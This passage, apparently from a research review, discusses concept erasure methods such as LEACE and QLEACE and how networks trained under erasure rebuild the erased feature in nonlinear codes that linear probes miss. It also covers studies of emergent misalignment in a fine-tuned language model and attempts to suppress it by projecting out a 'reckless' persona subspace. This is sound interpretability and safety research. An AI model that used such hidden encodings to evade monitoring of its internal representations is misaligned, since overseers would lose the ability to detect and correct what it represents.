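| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
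| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Quirke and Belrose give no unit for the figures in their table and describe them in the caption as increases, but the column for the original images shows that they are totals. The unit is probably ten thousand nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats per image, or 11.5 in this unit for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The highest value in the table, 11.41, is just below that.

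LEACE slowed learning but did not prevent it. If the unit is read this way, the MLP did better than assigning every class equal probability by an average of 0.87 nats per image on the original images and 0.60 after LEACE. Networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did no better on either version, so the smaller gain after LEACE was not due to a lack of capacity.

Quirke and Belrose describe the slowdown as consistent and roughly equal across architectures, but in the normalised data it ranges from 19% for the MLP to 2% for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's increase of 0.11 is no larger than the variation between seeds. LEACE removes at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the images remain easy to recognise. A convolutional network that relies mostly on shapes and textures may lose little when LEACE removes the differences between class means.

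### Why quadratic erasure backfired

QLEACE moves each class i with its own map:

T_i(x) = A_i (x − m_i) + m̄

Here m_i is the mean of class i, m̄ is the overall mean, and the matrix A_i transforms the covariance of class i into one shared by all classes. In one dimension, A_i is the average standard deviation of the classes divided by the standard deviation of class i.

Suppose a pixel has values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a mean of 0.5 in two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in class A and 0.4 in class B. QLEACE gives both classes a standard deviation of 0.3 by multiplying deviations from the mean by 1.5 in class A and 0.75 in class B. A white pixel therefore moves to 1.25 in class A and to 0.875 in class B. Before the edit, white pixels occurred in both classes and were weak evidence of the label. Afterwards, a single originally white pixel is enough to identify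 the label, even though the classes have the same mean and variance. Normalising the pixels first does not prevent this, because it only changes the range of each pixel.

ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned to use such traces on CIFAR-10. In the first epochs (passes over the training data), QLEACE slowed them more than any other eraser. After about 16 epochs the loss fell sharply and ended below the loss on the original images, which Quirke and Belrose call *backfiring*. ConvNeXt's description length dropped to 1.67, about a third of its value on unedited images. Swin also backfired, but it learned slowly for so long that its total description length was close to the LEACE figure. All the two- and three-layer MLPs backfired on CIFARNet, but the MLP learned almost nothing from the normalised CIFAR-10 images.

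Here, ConvNeXt used label information that the eraser had added to the images, rather than a remnant of the concept. New photographs would not contain that information.

The label-free eraser cannot add information about the class, yet ConvNeXt learned slightly faster on its output than on the original images (4.92 against 5.09). Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing high-variance directions acts like data augmentation, but their test was inconclusive. Faster learning on erased data than on the original images therefore does not prove that an eraser injected label information. The evidence that QLEACE did so is the size of the improvement and the fact that its map depends on the class.

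The gradient-based eraser adjusts the images directly until the class means and covariances nearly match, while keeping them close to the originals and within the valid pixel range. It made learning harder than LEACE did for all four architectures and did not backfire. Its edits also depend on the labels, so it is not guaranteed to avoid adding information, and it produces no map for editing new images.

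### Erasing inside a network while it trains

An eraser inside a network faces a harder problem, because the layers below it can change what they send. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed this in a two-layer linear network. The encoder computes Wx, a fixed projection P removes the directions that encode an unwanted feature x_c, and the output is w·PWx. Let W_c be the column of W that writes x_c into the hidden vector, and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Gradient descent then changes W_c at the rate

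dW_c/dt = −(Pw) · E[δ x_c]

The change lies along Pw, the direction the output layer already reads, and has no component in the removed directions. A new linear copy of the feature therefore starts growing immediately where the network can use it. The copy grows in proportion to the correlation between the network's error and the feature, so it grows only if the feature would help with the task.

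A natural response is to refit the projection during training. Fel and colleagues tried this with a single random seed in a small residual network that had one ReLU block below the eraser and one above it. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

- When they refitted every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear copy between refits. A linear probe predicted the feature with an R² of at least 0.90, and a fresh erasure cut accuracy to about 0.50.
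- When they refitted every 10 steps or more often, the linear probe's R² stayed at or below 0.014. An MLP probe reached 0.99, and accuracy after a fresh erasure was still 0.80.

With frequent refitting, the network kept using the feature in a form that linear erasure could not remove. Belrose and colleagues had wondered whether this would happen.

The nonlinear code is approximately a product of the unwanted feature b and a useful feature a. A ReLU unit that receives a + b produces such a product without any special training, because the part of its output that changes sign with b is

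½ (b + m), where m = ab / max(|a|, |b|)

If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, m is uncorrelated with b, so a linear eraser removes the first term and leaves the second. When a and b each equal +1 or −1, m equals ab. The next layer receives a and ab, whose signs agree exactly when b is positive. This is the four-cluster example again, which a ReLU layer can solve.

An MLP probe could already read the feature right after the first erasure, with an R² of 0.98. With further training, the code grew stronger and the block above learned to decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed that block, leaving only a linear output layer, the code was still present but accuracy fell to 0.50.

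The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, a pretrained image model, when it was fine-tuned to tell land birds from water birds. In the 2,066 training images, the background always matched the type of bird. With LEACE applied at block 9 and all weights trainable, a refitted linear probe detected the background at that block with an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. Similar information can remain after erasure in a frozen network, so these scores alone do not show how much of the encoding came from training.

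With erasure at DINOv2's last layer, however, the refitted nonlinear probe failed along with the linear one, so the network seems to have stopped encoding the background in that layer's output. The position of the eraser can therefore determine whether fine-tuning removes a concept or only hides it from linear probes.

### When the task does not need the concept

Training can also weaken a concept it was not designed to remove. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in a small autoencoder. Its inputs have 16 features, each present with a 10% chance, and its hidden vector has only four numbers. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis.

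They compared two methods. One fits LEACE to the presence of B. The other, *output suppression*, freezes the encoder and trains the output layer to keep its value for B small. The figures are averages over 30 networks.

| Edit | AUROC for B at the output | Squared error on A | Squared error on all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
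| Output suppression | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

LEACE removed B's axis, which also removed A. The network's error on A rose above 0.0413, the error of an output that is always zero. Output suppression preserved A but left B in the hidden vector. Restoring one parameter, the bias of B's output, raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820.

Samanta and colleagues then unfroze the encoder of the suppressed networks and trained them for another 5,000 steps. They measured the length of B's direction in the encoder and probed the hidden vector with logistic regression and with gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear classifier.

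| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe (AUROC) | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| The other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The other 15 outputs, B absent from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training only the other outputs almost eliminated B. The features are independent, so B's contribution to the shared vector only adds noise to the reconstruction of the others, and shrinking it lowers their error. By contrast, in Fel and colleagues' networks the unwanted feature helps with the task, and training rebuilds it.

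The linear probe fell to chance, but the tree probe reached an AUROC of 0.718. Empty inputs probably explain most of this difference. About 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features, and the hidden vector is then exactly zero unless B is present. A tree can detect tiny departures from zero, which alone would give an AUROC of about 0.68. Noise at 10% of the hidden vector's original size hides these departures, which fits the tree probe's drop to 0.506. A network with that much noise could therefore make little use of the surviving information.

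### Linear erasure while fine-tuning language models

None of these studies trained a language model under concept scrubbing. The closest test is in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one narrow domain can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf looked for the source of this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. He ran the model on identical responses, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The main directions of difference between the model's activations in the two cases spanned a small subspace.

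Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while projecting the reckless–cautious subspace out of its activations on every forward pass. Another language model judged 27.7% of answers misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, 27.5% with a random subspace of the same rank removed, and 0.0% with the reckless–cautious subspace removed. The misalignment did not return in a second epoch.

The fixed projection in the linear network suggests that the persona would be encoded in a new way, and this experiment cannot rule that out. Nadaf judged the model's answers but did not report training a new probe for the persona after the projected fine-tuning, so the persona could have survived in a form that did not affect the answers. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. Adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000, which suggests that the projection blocked more than the unwanted generalisation.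 The random control matched the number of removed dimensions but not how much of the activations those dimensions carried.

The subspace did return when Nadaf instead edited the weights of an already fine-tuned model. About 97% of the subspace extracted from the model's activations after the edit lay within the subspace the edit had cleared, and steering at the same strength as before brought the misalignment back.

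Softer constraints during training have also had mixed results. Nadaf cites a 2025 method that penalised a trait's direction, after which the model represented the trait along other directions. Nadaf also cites a 2026 penalty on misalignment features, under which misalignment re-emerged in a second epoch. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method that projects out chosen directions during training, cut misalignment by an order of magnitude. A penalty discourages the model from using a direction but leaves it available, whereas a projection removes it on every pass. This may explain the different results, but the studies also used different models, directions and training lengths.
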